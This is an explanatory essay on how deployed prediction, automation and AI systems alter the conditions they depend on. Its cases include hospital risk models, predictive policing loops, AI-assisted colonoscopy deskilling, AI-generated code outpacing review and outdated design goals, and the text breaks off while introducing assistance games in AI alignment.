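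Medical researchers often judge a model by its AUC ("area under the curve"). For a model that predicts death, this is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who lived, counting ties as half. An AUC of 1 means the model ranks every such pair correctly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose a hospital's model divides 200 patients into two groups of 100. Without extra treatment, 40 people in the high-risk group and 10 in the low-risk group would die, which gives an AUC of 0.70. The hospital now treats everybody in the high-risk group, and only 10 of them die. Both groups now have the same death rate, so the AUC drops to 0.50. By this measure the model is no better than chance, although it helped the hospital save 30 lives.

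Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, argue that this should be common. The better a model and the treatment work, they write, the faster the model will appear to degrade. Their perspective article explains why to expect the effect but does not measure how often it happens. They also warn that refitting the model may not be the best response. If the hospital in the example retrained its model on the new records, the model would predict a 10 percent chance of death for patients in the high-risk group. Staff who trusted it would stop the extra treatment, and 30 more people would die before the next retraining restored the warning. The hospital would alternate between two models, like the traffic app.

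Lenert and colleagues recommend modelling the outcome and the treatment together. The hospital's model could then predict that a patient has a 40 percent risk without treatment and 10 percent with it, and both predictions could remain true after doctors acted on them. But the prediction is then a causal claim about the treatment's effect. As with the borrowers' debts, past records cannot settle such a claim unless they account for every important reason doctors treated some patients and not others.

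### Pessimistic forecasts that come true

A forecast has the opposite effect when doctors withhold treatment from patients who seem unlikely to benefit. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital reserves it for people with a good chance of surviving six months. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, and the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefited most from it.

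Suppose, using invented numbers, there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. When the hospital gave everyone radiotherapy, 60 patients with fast-growing tumours and 40 with slow-growing ones died within six months. Without radiotherapy, 80 of the patients with fast-growing tumours die in that time.

| | Deaths in the high-risk group | Deaths in the low-risk group | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that prompts treatment, before use | 40 | 10 | 0.70 |
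| The same warning, in use | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Radiotherapy forecast, before use | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| The same forecast, in use | 80 | 40 | 0.71 |

The AUC improves because 20 more patients die. Anyone who monitored only the accuracy of the two models would keep the one that leads to these deaths instead of the one that saves lives.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens in a simple setting. They assume that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and that it now uses the model to sort patients into two groups and treats only one. If the treatment helps both groups and the hospital gives it to those with the better forecast, the AUC cannot fall. If the hospital used to treat everyone, the AUC rises because the patients with the worse forecast have lost a treatment that helped them. If it used to treat no one, the AUC rises because the patients with the better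 forecast have gained a treatment that helps them. An evaluator therefore can't interpret the change in accuracy without knowing how doctors treated patients before.

They also calculated results for a range of invented patient populations. Harmful models with a steady or rising AUC appeared even when the effect of treatment was moderate, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. The problem can therefore occur without extreme conditions, but because the calculations used no patient records, they cannot show how many hospitals have it.

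Another of their theorems concerns calibration. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 40 percent risk, 40 percent have the outcome. They prove that a model calibrated both before and after doctors start using it for treatment decisions has not improved those decisions. If doctors change a patient group's treatment and this changes the group's risk, the old prediction is no longer correct. The prediction can stay correct only if doctors treat the group as before or the new treatment works as well as the old one. Such a model might still help a hospital plan its beds or help patients decide how to spend their time, because the theorem covers only the choice of treatment.

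Retraining can make a self-fulfilling forecast worse. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated this in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, using the records of 31,269 intensive-care patients, about 10 percent of whom had died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted that a patient would die and the simulated doctor believed it, the researchers changed the patient's record from survival to death, as if the doctor had given only palliative care. When the model failed to predict a death, they left the record unchanged, assuming the patient would have died anyway. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

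The researchers set the model to give a false alarm for 20 percent of the patients who survived. When the doctors believed every prediction, this rate kept rising over dozens of updates, while the AUC stayed almost level. The model still ranked patients in much the same order, but it placed more and more of them above the alarm threshold. The researchers moved the threshold after each update to bring the false-alarm rate back to 20 percent, but they calculated the rate partly from the altered records, so they misjudged it, as did the simulated bank that believed it was rejecting 5 percent of honest applicants.

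In another experiment, Adam and colleagues updated a different type of model year by year. A model trained on 1996 and 1997 records and never updated did worse than one retrained on the true records, but better than one retrained on the altered records. Earlier research had recommended retraining on only the past year's data after the hospital switched to a new record system, but this was among the worst methods when the model influenced the outcomes. Recent data help a model keep up with external drift, but they also contain the most change caused by the model itself.

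The simulation exaggerates the danger in one respect, because patients whom doctors wrongly expect to die do not always die. Sceptical doctors reduced the effect considerably. The model's influence on deaths was also an assumption, so the results show what retraining would do if that influence existed, not how strong it is in real hospitals.

Doctors may be unable to tell from ordinary records whether an untreated patient would have survived with treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO (a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body) to anyone with less than a 10 percent chance of survival. If the rule excludes patients who have had stem-cell transplants, and ECMO later improves enough to save some of them, nobody will notice, because none of them receive it. According to *The self-fulfilling prophecy in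 medicine*, a prophecy can hinder learning even when it doesn't change the outcome. A patient who dies after doctors withdraw treatment might have died anyway, and the record looks the same either way. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, though this leaves less to learn from.

### Patrols and the crimes they record

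Predictive policing programs use records of past crime to suggest where police should patrol. They can create a feedback loop without changing the amount of crime, because officers can discover crimes only in the places they visit. A bank has a similar problem when its investigators label only the payments its detector flags.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models predictive policing with an urn of red and black balls. Each colour stands for a neighbourhood, and each ball is a crime on record there. A ball is drawn and put back every day, and the only officer goes to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of that colour is added, which makes a return visit more likely. The aim is to divide the visits in proportion to crime.

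Suppose that both neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The visits should be split evenly, but every long-run split, from all red to all black, is equally likely. In half of all runs, luck in the early draws gives one neighbourhood at least three-quarters of the visits. Now suppose an officer has a 10 percent chance of discovering a crime in one neighbourhood and an 11 percent chance in the other. The second should get about 52 percent of the visits, but Ensign and colleagues prove that it will eventually get practically all of them.

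They also simulated patrols in Oakland, California, using data from an earlier study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. The police had recorded 609 drug incidents in one area and 7 in another, but estimates based on health surveys put drug use at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day. By those estimates, the first area should have received 61 percent of the patrols. In the urn simulation, it eventually received all of them. The researchers then ran an implementation of PredPol, a commercial program that assumes each crime raises the chance of more crimes nearby, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. PredPol's allocations varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct share.

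Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the discovered crimes before the program learns from them. If police go to one neighbourhood 90 percent of the time, the program should discard 90 percent of the crimes they discover there, and only 10 percent of those they discover in the other. This cancels the effect of the extra visits. In the simulations, both the urn and PredPol then settled around the correct shares, without changes to PredPol's internal workings.

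A police department could object that it learns about most crime from residents, who report burglaries and stolen cars wherever the patrols are. A program that uses only these reports has no such loop. Ensign and colleagues include reports in a later version of the urn, and their formula shows how much difference the mixture makes. The figures below are for the neighbourhoods with rates of 10 and 11 percent.

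| Weight given to residents' reports | Share of patrols sent to the neighbourhood with more crime |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% (the correct share) | 52% |

Giving reports even a small weight stops the runaway, and giving them equal weight leaves an error of little more than one percentage point. The error is larger where crime rates differ more. For the two Oakland areas, the formula with equal weights gives 66 percent instead of 61. Ensign and colleagues consider this a serious limitation, because police gain most from predictions when crime rates differ. In their simulations, PredPol also remained prone to the loop even when they added many reported crimes. Still, the objection limits the extreme result to crimes that police mostly discover themselves, such as drug offences. That result is a poor guide to a program that predicts burglaries from victims'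 calls.

Residents' reports can also misrepresent how much crime occurs. The formula assumes that people report crime at its true rate everywhere, regardless of police presence, but Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that reporting varies by area and type of crime. If people in one neighbourhood distrust the police and rarely call them, a program that relies on calls will send too few patrols there. The proposed remedy might not fix this, because it corrects only for how often officers visit.

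The urn model also leaves out any effect of patrols on crime itself. Perdomo and colleagues mention that patrols may deter crime. If so, officers would find less and less crime in the areas they patrolled most, and the program would begin to send them elsewhere. Deterrence would therefore counteract the runaway loop. But it would also make a correct prediction look wrong, as good treatment does in a hospital, because the neighbourhood that most needed the patrols would have fewer crimes on record.

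## How users and organisations rearrange work around a system

People who use a system every day usually want it to work, but over months they change how they divide their tasks, what they check and which skills they practise. Designers rely on domain assumptions about all of these, often without writing them down, so using the system can make those assumptions false even when everybody cooperates with it.

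### Tools that change the task

An accountant who drew up a budget on paper had to redo the totals after every change, so testing many versions took too long. Early spreadsheet programs recalculated the totals immediately, and people began to test dozens of versions to see what would happen if sales fell or the rent went up. This new work led them to want charts and links between sheets, which few people using a paper ledger would have asked for.

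John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson, who study how people use computers, call this pattern the task-artifact cycle. Designers build a tool for a task, the tool changes the task, and the changed task needs another tool. In the notation of the gym example, designers study the work under K₀, but people use the resulting tool under K(S). The cycle can change what people want the work to achieve, but it causes difficulties for designers even when the purpose stays the same.

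Carroll and Rosson did not expect designers to stop the cycle. In "Getting Around the Task-Artifact Cycle" (1992), they recommended writing short stories about people using a proposed tool, then listing the good and bad effects each feature might have on them. For a spreadsheet, designers might note that instant totals encourage people to explore, but also to trust figures nobody has checked.

Coding agents, AI programs that write and change software with little supervision, have already created new work for software projects. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) surveyed popular, active projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. One in four had a file of instructions for agents on matters such as how to test the code and work with others. Project members keep editing these files, so they now maintain instructions for the tool as well as the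 software.

### Designing for work that does not exist yet

Designers can watch how people work today, but they need to know how people will work after the new system arrives. David Woods and Sidney Dekker called this the envisioned world problem in "Anticipating the Effects of Technological Change" (2000). They warned that people involved in a project imagine different futures, leave most of the details vague and ignore what happened when similar technology arrived elsewhere, yet are often confident in their predictions.

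Suppose a hospital is buying software that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines a patient's bowel. The manager expects doctors to find more growths, the doctors expect to finish sooner, and the head of training expects trainees to learn from the marks. The designers can't find out which expectations are right by interviewing the doctors, because the doctors have never worked with the software. A trial gives the doctors some experience, but a short trial shows only how they work in the first few weeks.

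### What automation leaves to people

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a change that designers often fail to foresee. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to an operator. The operator therefore keeps the hardest cases but loses the routine work that used to provide practice. When the automation fails, something unusual has probably happened, and the operator needs more skill than before.

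Bainbridge added that an automatic system may work well at first because its operators learned their skills by doing the job manually. Their successors will not have had that experience. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator.

Her argument also shows why lost skill is hard to measure. Suppose an operator used to deal with 200 faults a year, solving all 190 routine ones and 7 of the 10 difficult ones, a success rate of 98.5 percent. If a new controller takes over the routine faults, the operator's success rate drops to 70 percent without any loss of skill. Only a further drop, say to 5 of the 10, would suggest that the operator had got worse. To detect this, researchers have to compare faults of equal difficulty before and after the automation.

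### Doctors without their AI

A study of colonoscopies in Poland came close to this comparison. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. They then randomly chose the dates on which doctors would have it.

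*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Their detection rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

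Although the dates were random, the comparison of "before" with "after" was not randomised. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the fall could also reflect a longer trend, the season or a change in the kinds of patients. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31 percent lower. They could not adjust fully for the reason for each examination, because it was missing from more than a third of the records.

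Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against assuming that AI alone caused the decline. Workload is another possible cause. The same doctors performed 795 of the study's examinations before the AI arrived and 1,382 afterwards, with and without AI, so they may have been more tired or hurried.

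These figures also make loss of practice an unlikely explanation. The doctors still performed almost half of the later examinations unaided, far more manual practice than Bainbridge's short period in each shift. If AI caused the fall, they may have come to rely on its marks and searched less carefully on days without them. That would need a different remedy, because more unaided practice would not necessarily make them more attentive.

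The fall was larger in centres with higher starting rates, which surprised the researchers, according to The Hospitalist. Chance alone would tend to produce this pattern, because a centre with an unusually high rate in one three-month period will tend to have a lower one in the next. The number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) per examination did not fall, but there were too few to support a firm conclusion.

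A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through a period without AI, a period with it and a second period without it. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is easier to record than an adenoma because it needs no laboratory test.

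| | Poland, experienced doctors | Norway, experienced doctors | Norway, inexperienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Detection before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Detection with AI | Not part of the main comparison | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Detection without AI, afterwards | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

The small fall among experienced Norwegian doctors could easily be due to chance, since their results are compatible with anything from a 24 percent drop in the odds of detection to a 12 percent rise. This range excludes a drop as large as the Polish estimate, but not a smaller one. The inexperienced doctors seemed to keep part of their improvement, but the difference almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor performed each examination. The three doctors with the lowest starting rates did few examinations in the last period, which raised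 the group's overall rate. The doctors had also agreed to take part, so they knew researchers would examine their results, which may have kept them alert.

In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, a retrospective study of six doctors, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that those who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that using AI makes doctors worse at finding growths unaided, but the Polish result is a good reason to keep checking whether it does.

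If the loss is real, its importance depends on how often doctors work without AI. Suppose AI raises the detection rate 8 percentage points above its original level, but the unaided rate falls by 6. Overall detection would rise by 6.6 percentage points at a hospital that uses AI for nine examinations in ten, but fall by 4.6 points at one that uses it for one in ten. A trial that compared the same doctors with and without AI would overstate the benefit, because their unaided work would have got worse. The Polish study does not test the other half of Bainbridge's argument, that automation leaves people with the hardest cases, because the dates on which doctors lacked AI were random.

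### More code for the same reviewers

Programmers on a team submit a code change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before the team merges it into the main code. The review catches mistakes and gives a second person some knowledge of the code. It depends on the domain assumption that colleagues have time to read each other's changes.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline.

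AI may not account for the whole increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and used colleagues whose use had not changed to adjust for company-wide trends. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent at the level of use in April 2026. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the exact figure is uncertain, and some other methods gave smaller estimates. Starting to use AI raised output by about 12 percent, and the rest of the gain built up over months of use.

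The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, these figures work out to roughly the following numbers.

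| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and left a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The company's target was based on merged pull requests, so it measured the increase in output but not the change in review.

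The effect on the software is less clear. He and colleagues found no increase in the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out defects that take longer to surface, or code that will be hard to change because nobody understands it.

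People may also game an announced target, as Goodhart's law predicts. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most about a fifth of the gain. Bug fixes increased faster than pull requests in general, and the researchers could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones that the AI had introduced.

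Studies of public projects differ on how often people review pull requests made with AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people wrote with AI in its open-source sample closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from AI developers and other large organisations. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests with no sign of AI, and the rate for those with signs of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, so a small number of prolific contributors may account for most of it.

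### From code to finished software

More code does not mean proportionally more software for people to use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The figures below are their estimates of the combined effect of code-completion tools, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

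| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for use) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to bottlenecks. People still have to review changes, combine them and decide when to publish, and extra code is a poor substitute for this work. In their model, they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which measures how easily code and human work can replace each other. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra human work.

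A simplified version with a single stage and equal weights shows what 0.25 implies. If C is the amount of code and H the amount of human work, both equal to 1 at the start, then

output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling C while H stays at 1 raises output by 21 percent. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26 percent. For a larger gain, the organisation has to change the human part of the process. Demirer made this point to MIT Sloan, advising firms to look for where people spend too much time.

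The bottleneck explanation fits the figures, but another possibility is that AI leads people to write programs they never intend to release, which would increase code without increasing releases. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, makes a related point in a survey of 349 technical workers. If a researcher uses AI to build an interactive data display that would otherwise have taken too long to be worthwhile, the time saved would exaggerate the value gained.

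Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data leave out most software that companies write for their own use, so the benefits of that software could be larger.

### Developers who no longer want to work without AI

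*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports the best-known experiment on AI and programming, though its result is now a historical one about early tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 developers 246 tasks in projects they knew well and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Their mistake supports Woods and Dekker's warning about confident predictions and shows that people can misjudge a tool's effect even after using it.

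METR, where Becker and colleagues work, began a similar experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten had taken 18 percent less time with AI and the new recruits 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered the estimates unreliable because the developers most enthusiastic about AI were refusing to take part.

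Participants in METR's study had to agree to do about half of their tasks without AI. More developers than before declined to take part, even though METR paid $50 an hour for work on tasks they chose themselves. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking a taxi.

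Many developers still accept some work without AI, and METR thinks these problems affect only a minority of developers and tasks. Pay lower than the first experiment's $150 an hour probably contributed too. But the missing tasks are likely to be those on which AI helps most, so the true speed-up is probably larger than the estimate. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task took.

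METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. This would stop developers from choosing tasks to suit the experiment, but even fewer developers might agree to take part. As AI becomes part of ordinary work, researchers find it harder to observe the same work without it.

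### Planned routines and skills nobody needs

Organisations can plan some of this rearrangement. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, draws ten patterns from two case studies of predictive maintenance, in which software forecasts when machines will need repair. In these patterns, people have specific jobs around the software. For example, specialists interpret its output together, adapt their workflow and refine the rules for improving the system. Two case studies can show that such routines are workable, but not how much they improve results in general.

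Herrmann also cautions that managers' rules take effect only as far as staff adopt them in practice, and that working conventions develop gradually. A plan therefore needs to be revised after people have tried it. He and colleagues recommend that software companies set targets for review as well as output, decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and track the code that no person reads. They compare the slow gains at the company they studied with the large investments in computers between the 1970s and the 1990s, which raised productivity only when firms also reorganised their work and taught people new skills.

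Some lost skills do not need protecting. Yao (2026) notes in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* that most people no longer navigate by the stars or calculate with logarithm tables. Somebody whose calculator breaks can borrow another. If designers treated every loss of skill as a failure, they would have to reject many useful tools.

Yao distinguishes such skills from the understanding that people need to judge a tool's results. A doctor need not calculate every risk score by hand, but should notice when a score makes no sense for the patient. Yao's argument is conceptual and does not establish how much practice a doctor needs to keep that ability. In colonoscopy, hospitals could safely let doctors' ability to find growths without AI decline only if they never had to examine patients without it and it rarely missed a growth that an attentive doctor would have found.

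## How the goal set at design time becomes outdated

Whether a lost skill matters depends on what people want a practice to achieve, which can also change. Suppose that in 2021 a college introduced a program to mark take-home essays, and told the programmers it should "grade the essay fairly". Everybody took this to mean that students who understood the subject better should get higher marks, whoever they were. The programmers trained the program to predict the marks experienced examiners would give. Five years later, most of the students use AI writing tools, and some complain that the marks are unfair. They could be complaining about any of four failures.

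### Four failures of one marking program

The simplest possibility is that the program has got worse at predicting examiners' marks. Essays written with AI may be longer and smoother than those in its training data. If the program used to match the examiner's grade nine times in ten and now does so only seven times in ten, the college can keep the same goal and retrain the program on a batch of recent essays marked by examiners.

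But the program could match the examiners every time and still fail to show who understands the subject. Yao calls the essay a proxy for a student's understanding and judgement, and argues that generative AI weakens it. Suppose 50 of 100 students understand the subject. Before AI tools, 45 of them wrote good essays, and so did 10 of the other 50, so 82 percent of the good essays (45 of 55) came from students who understood. If the tools raise those numbers to 48 and 40, the share drops to 55 percent (48 of 88). Retraining the program can't help, because the examiners are reading the same essays. The college needs different evidence, and Yao suggests asking students to defend their essays aloud or respond to new constraints in class. Yao gives no measurements, but cover letters on Freelancer.com became less useful to employers in much the same way.

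The words in the goal can also change their meaning. "The student's essay" used to mean that the student had written the sentences and worked out the argument, and the two nearly always went together. Now one student asks a chatbot for objections and revises her argument to answer them, while another writes every word of a shallow essay alone. Yao thinks the first may have exercised more judgement. Two examiners could agree on every detail of how she worked and still disagree about whether the essay is hers. More data won't settle that disagreement, so the college has to decide what the words cover, as banks did with payments that fraudsters trick customers into authorising.

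Finally, people's goals may change. The college can still test how well students write unaided by putting them in a room without computers, but teachers and employers may now care more about whether a graduate can direct a writing tool and catch its mistakes. The college would then have little use for a program that measures unaided writing, even if it did so perfectly.

In the satisfaction argument, K, S ⊢ R, the four failures occur in different places.

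| What has gone wrong | Place in the argument | How the college could find out | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program predicts examiners' marks less well | The program no longer meets S | Compare its marks with examiners' marks on recent essays | Retrain the program |
| Examiners' marks no longer show who understands | K is false | Compare the marks with the results of oral exams | Collect different evidence |
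| People disagree about what counts as the student's own essay | A term in R has changed its meaning | Describe to examiners exactly how some students worked, and see whether they classify the essays alike | Decide what the term covers |
| The college wants students to learn something else | R has changed | Ask teachers, students and employers what graduates should be able to do | Set a new goal |

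If a college mistakes one of the last three failures for the first, it will retrain the program. The program will then more accurately predict marks that the college should no longer rely on.

Most of this drift is external, because the marking program did not bring AI writing tools into the college. Some of it could be induced, because students may learn which phrases earn higher marks from the program, as Goodhart's law predicts.

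### The argument that goals expire

The case of the essay suggests a general argument against fixing a system's goal in advance:

1. To build or test a system, designers have to express its purpose as an operational goal, one definite enough to measure, such as agreement with examiners.
2. Meeting the operational goal serves the purpose only while certain facts about the practice hold, and while people understand and want the purpose as they did at the start.
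3. These facts, meanings and wants change, sometimes because people are using the system.
4. Designers cannot foresee every such change and build in the right response.
5. So a system that keeps pursuing its original operational goal will eventually stop serving the purpose people have for it.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third is true of some practices much more than others. Some SpamAssassin rules worked for years, and the purpose of printing address labels has hardly changed in decades. If a college replaces its marking program every four years, the program may be gone before its goal becomes outdated.

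The fourth premise is also weaker than it seems. The designers could not have foreseen ChatGPT in detail, but they could have told the college to compare marks with oral exams every year, which would have shown that marks were no longer a reliable proxy, whatever the cause. The college would still have had to work out what to do next, and the comparison would not have revealed a change in what people wanted. The argument therefore shows that a fixed goal can become outdated even if the system's designers made no mistake, but it does not establish how soon, since "eventually" could mean one year or fifty.

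### Do higher goals last?

Perhaps only operational goals become outdated. In 2021 the college wanted to measure what its students could do, and in 2026 it still does. If it replaces the essay with an oral exam, that is because the essay no longer serves this higher goal. Nobody could say that the proxy had failed unless some goal had lasted. On this view, the designers gave the program too specific a goal and should have aimed at the higher one from the start.

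Nobody can build a program to "measure what the student can do" without making the phrase more precise. Say that Ana scores 70 in an unaided exam and 75 when she can use AI, while Ben scores 55 and 85. Which student can do more depends on whether they may use AI. Before programmers can train or test anything, somebody has to decide which tools students may use, how long they have and whether they may work together. These decisions produce another operational goal, which can become outdated like the last one.

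Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Boundaries of Automation*, arguing that a broad aim such as writing a paper guides people but leaves open what would count as success, and that in some activities the target becomes definite only as people react to drafts and alternatives. For example, a buyer who begins by caring equally about quality and cost may give quality more weight after seeing that all the options cost about the same. This example is not quite convincing, since the buyer may have been willing to pay the same amount for extra quality all along and has only learned the prices. In either case, though, the buyer could not have told the system's designers the right weights in advance.

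The reply shows why the college can't build a program directly to its higher goal, but it doesn't show that the goal has changed. Although the goal is too vague to train a program on, the college can still use it to reject a bad proxy. Suppose 48 of the 50 students who understand the subject write good essays, but so do 40 of the 50 who don't. The essay is then a poor measure of "what students can do" on almost any reading of the phrase.

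Higher goals also last partly because they rule out so little. "Measure how well the student writes unaided" is easier to test than "measure what the student can do", but more likely to become outdated. Even the second goal could become outdated if the college decided to grade teams instead of individuals. "Do what is good for students" might last for centuries, but it would hardly help a programmer.

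### Problems that change as people work on them

In "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber contrasted "tame" problems, such as solving an equation, with the "wicked" problems of social policy. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because people's understanding of it depends on the solutions they are considering. Every attempt to solve it also has consequences that planners cannot undo. Once a city has built a motorway, for example, people move house and change jobs because of it, so removing the motorway would not return the city to its earlier state.

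The college would face a similar problem if it banned AI and bought software to detect it. Yao warns that such policies can encourage students to comply mechanically or try to beat the system, and can burden those who rely on language support or assistive technology. Students who had never used AI might start keeping records to prove it. If the college later lifted the ban, it would still have to deal with the mistrust, and fair grading would now include not accusing innocent students, which nobody had needed to mention in 2021. But Rittel and Webber did not claim every problem is like this, and marking an arithmetic test is still fairly tame.

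In "Design for Value Change", the philosopher Ibo van de Poel distinguishes several ways values can change during a technology's life. New values can appear, and existing ones can become relevant to the technology, gain or lose priority, take on a new meaning, or lead people to set different requirements. Privacy, for example, becomes relevant to marking once the college asks students to hand in the full history of their drafts. These distinctions make the dispute about higher goals less stark, because fairness can remain a value while its meaning, its priority and the requirements it leads to change. Van de Poel recommends technologies that people can adapt later, which leaves open who should have the authority to revise the goal.

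Sometimes people have not agreed on a goal even at design time. Bhardwaj and Faraj (2025), in *A Quality of Mercy Is Not Trained*, followed the development of a program to schedule operations at a Canadian hospital. They attended 23 meetings, shadowed the scheduling clerks for 82 hours and conducted 56 interviews. In the meetings, surgeons described scheduling as applying rules they had already set. But the clerks, who took no part in the development, judged whether each patient was ready, allowed for surgeons who tended to run late, and considered how much a cancellation would harm someone who had travelled far or arranged childcare.

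The hospital's priorities conflicted. Administrators mainly wanted to treat the people who had waited longest, but a nurse manager asked whether a patient who had waited almost a year should go ahead of one with cancer. The designers also prioritised patients whose operations the hospital had already cancelled, but the system counted only cancellations on the day of surgery. One man who had chartered a plane to get there did not qualify. The program's training data were also unreliable, because some surgeons booked operations under codes whose average times were shorter than they expected to need, and specialties differed on whether to count preparation time.

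Bhardwaj and Faraj conclude that scheduling has no stable ground truth, meaning no settled standard of a correct schedule for a program to learn. Some of their examples support this better than others. The rule about cancellations is a bad proxy, but the designers could improve it by counting cancellations made the night before. The conflict between waiting time and urgency is harder to resolve. The hospital could adopt a rule that cancer always comes first, but it would have to choose that goal itself because the data don't contain an answer. The study shows that designers can fix a goal that the people in the practice never agreed on. It covers one hospital while the program was still in development, so it can't show whether anyone's priorities changed afterwards.

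### Fixed rewards and assistance games

The field of AI alignment tries to make AI systems act as people want. It usually represents an operational goal as a reward function, R, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. The system looks for the way of acting with the highest expected total reward. Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developers train the model to produce the kind people preferred.

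*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) argues that nobody can write a reward function in advance that leads to correct behaviour in every situation. A fixed reward also has the weaknesses of the college's goal, because it is based on what certain people wanted, or appeared to want, when they gave their feedback. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that if people form their preferences partly by interacting with a system, the system helps produce the signals it is supposed to optimise.

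Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a different arrangement, now usually called an assistance game. A person and a machine act together and share one reward, but at first only the person knows what it is. They try to maximise

the expected value of Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)

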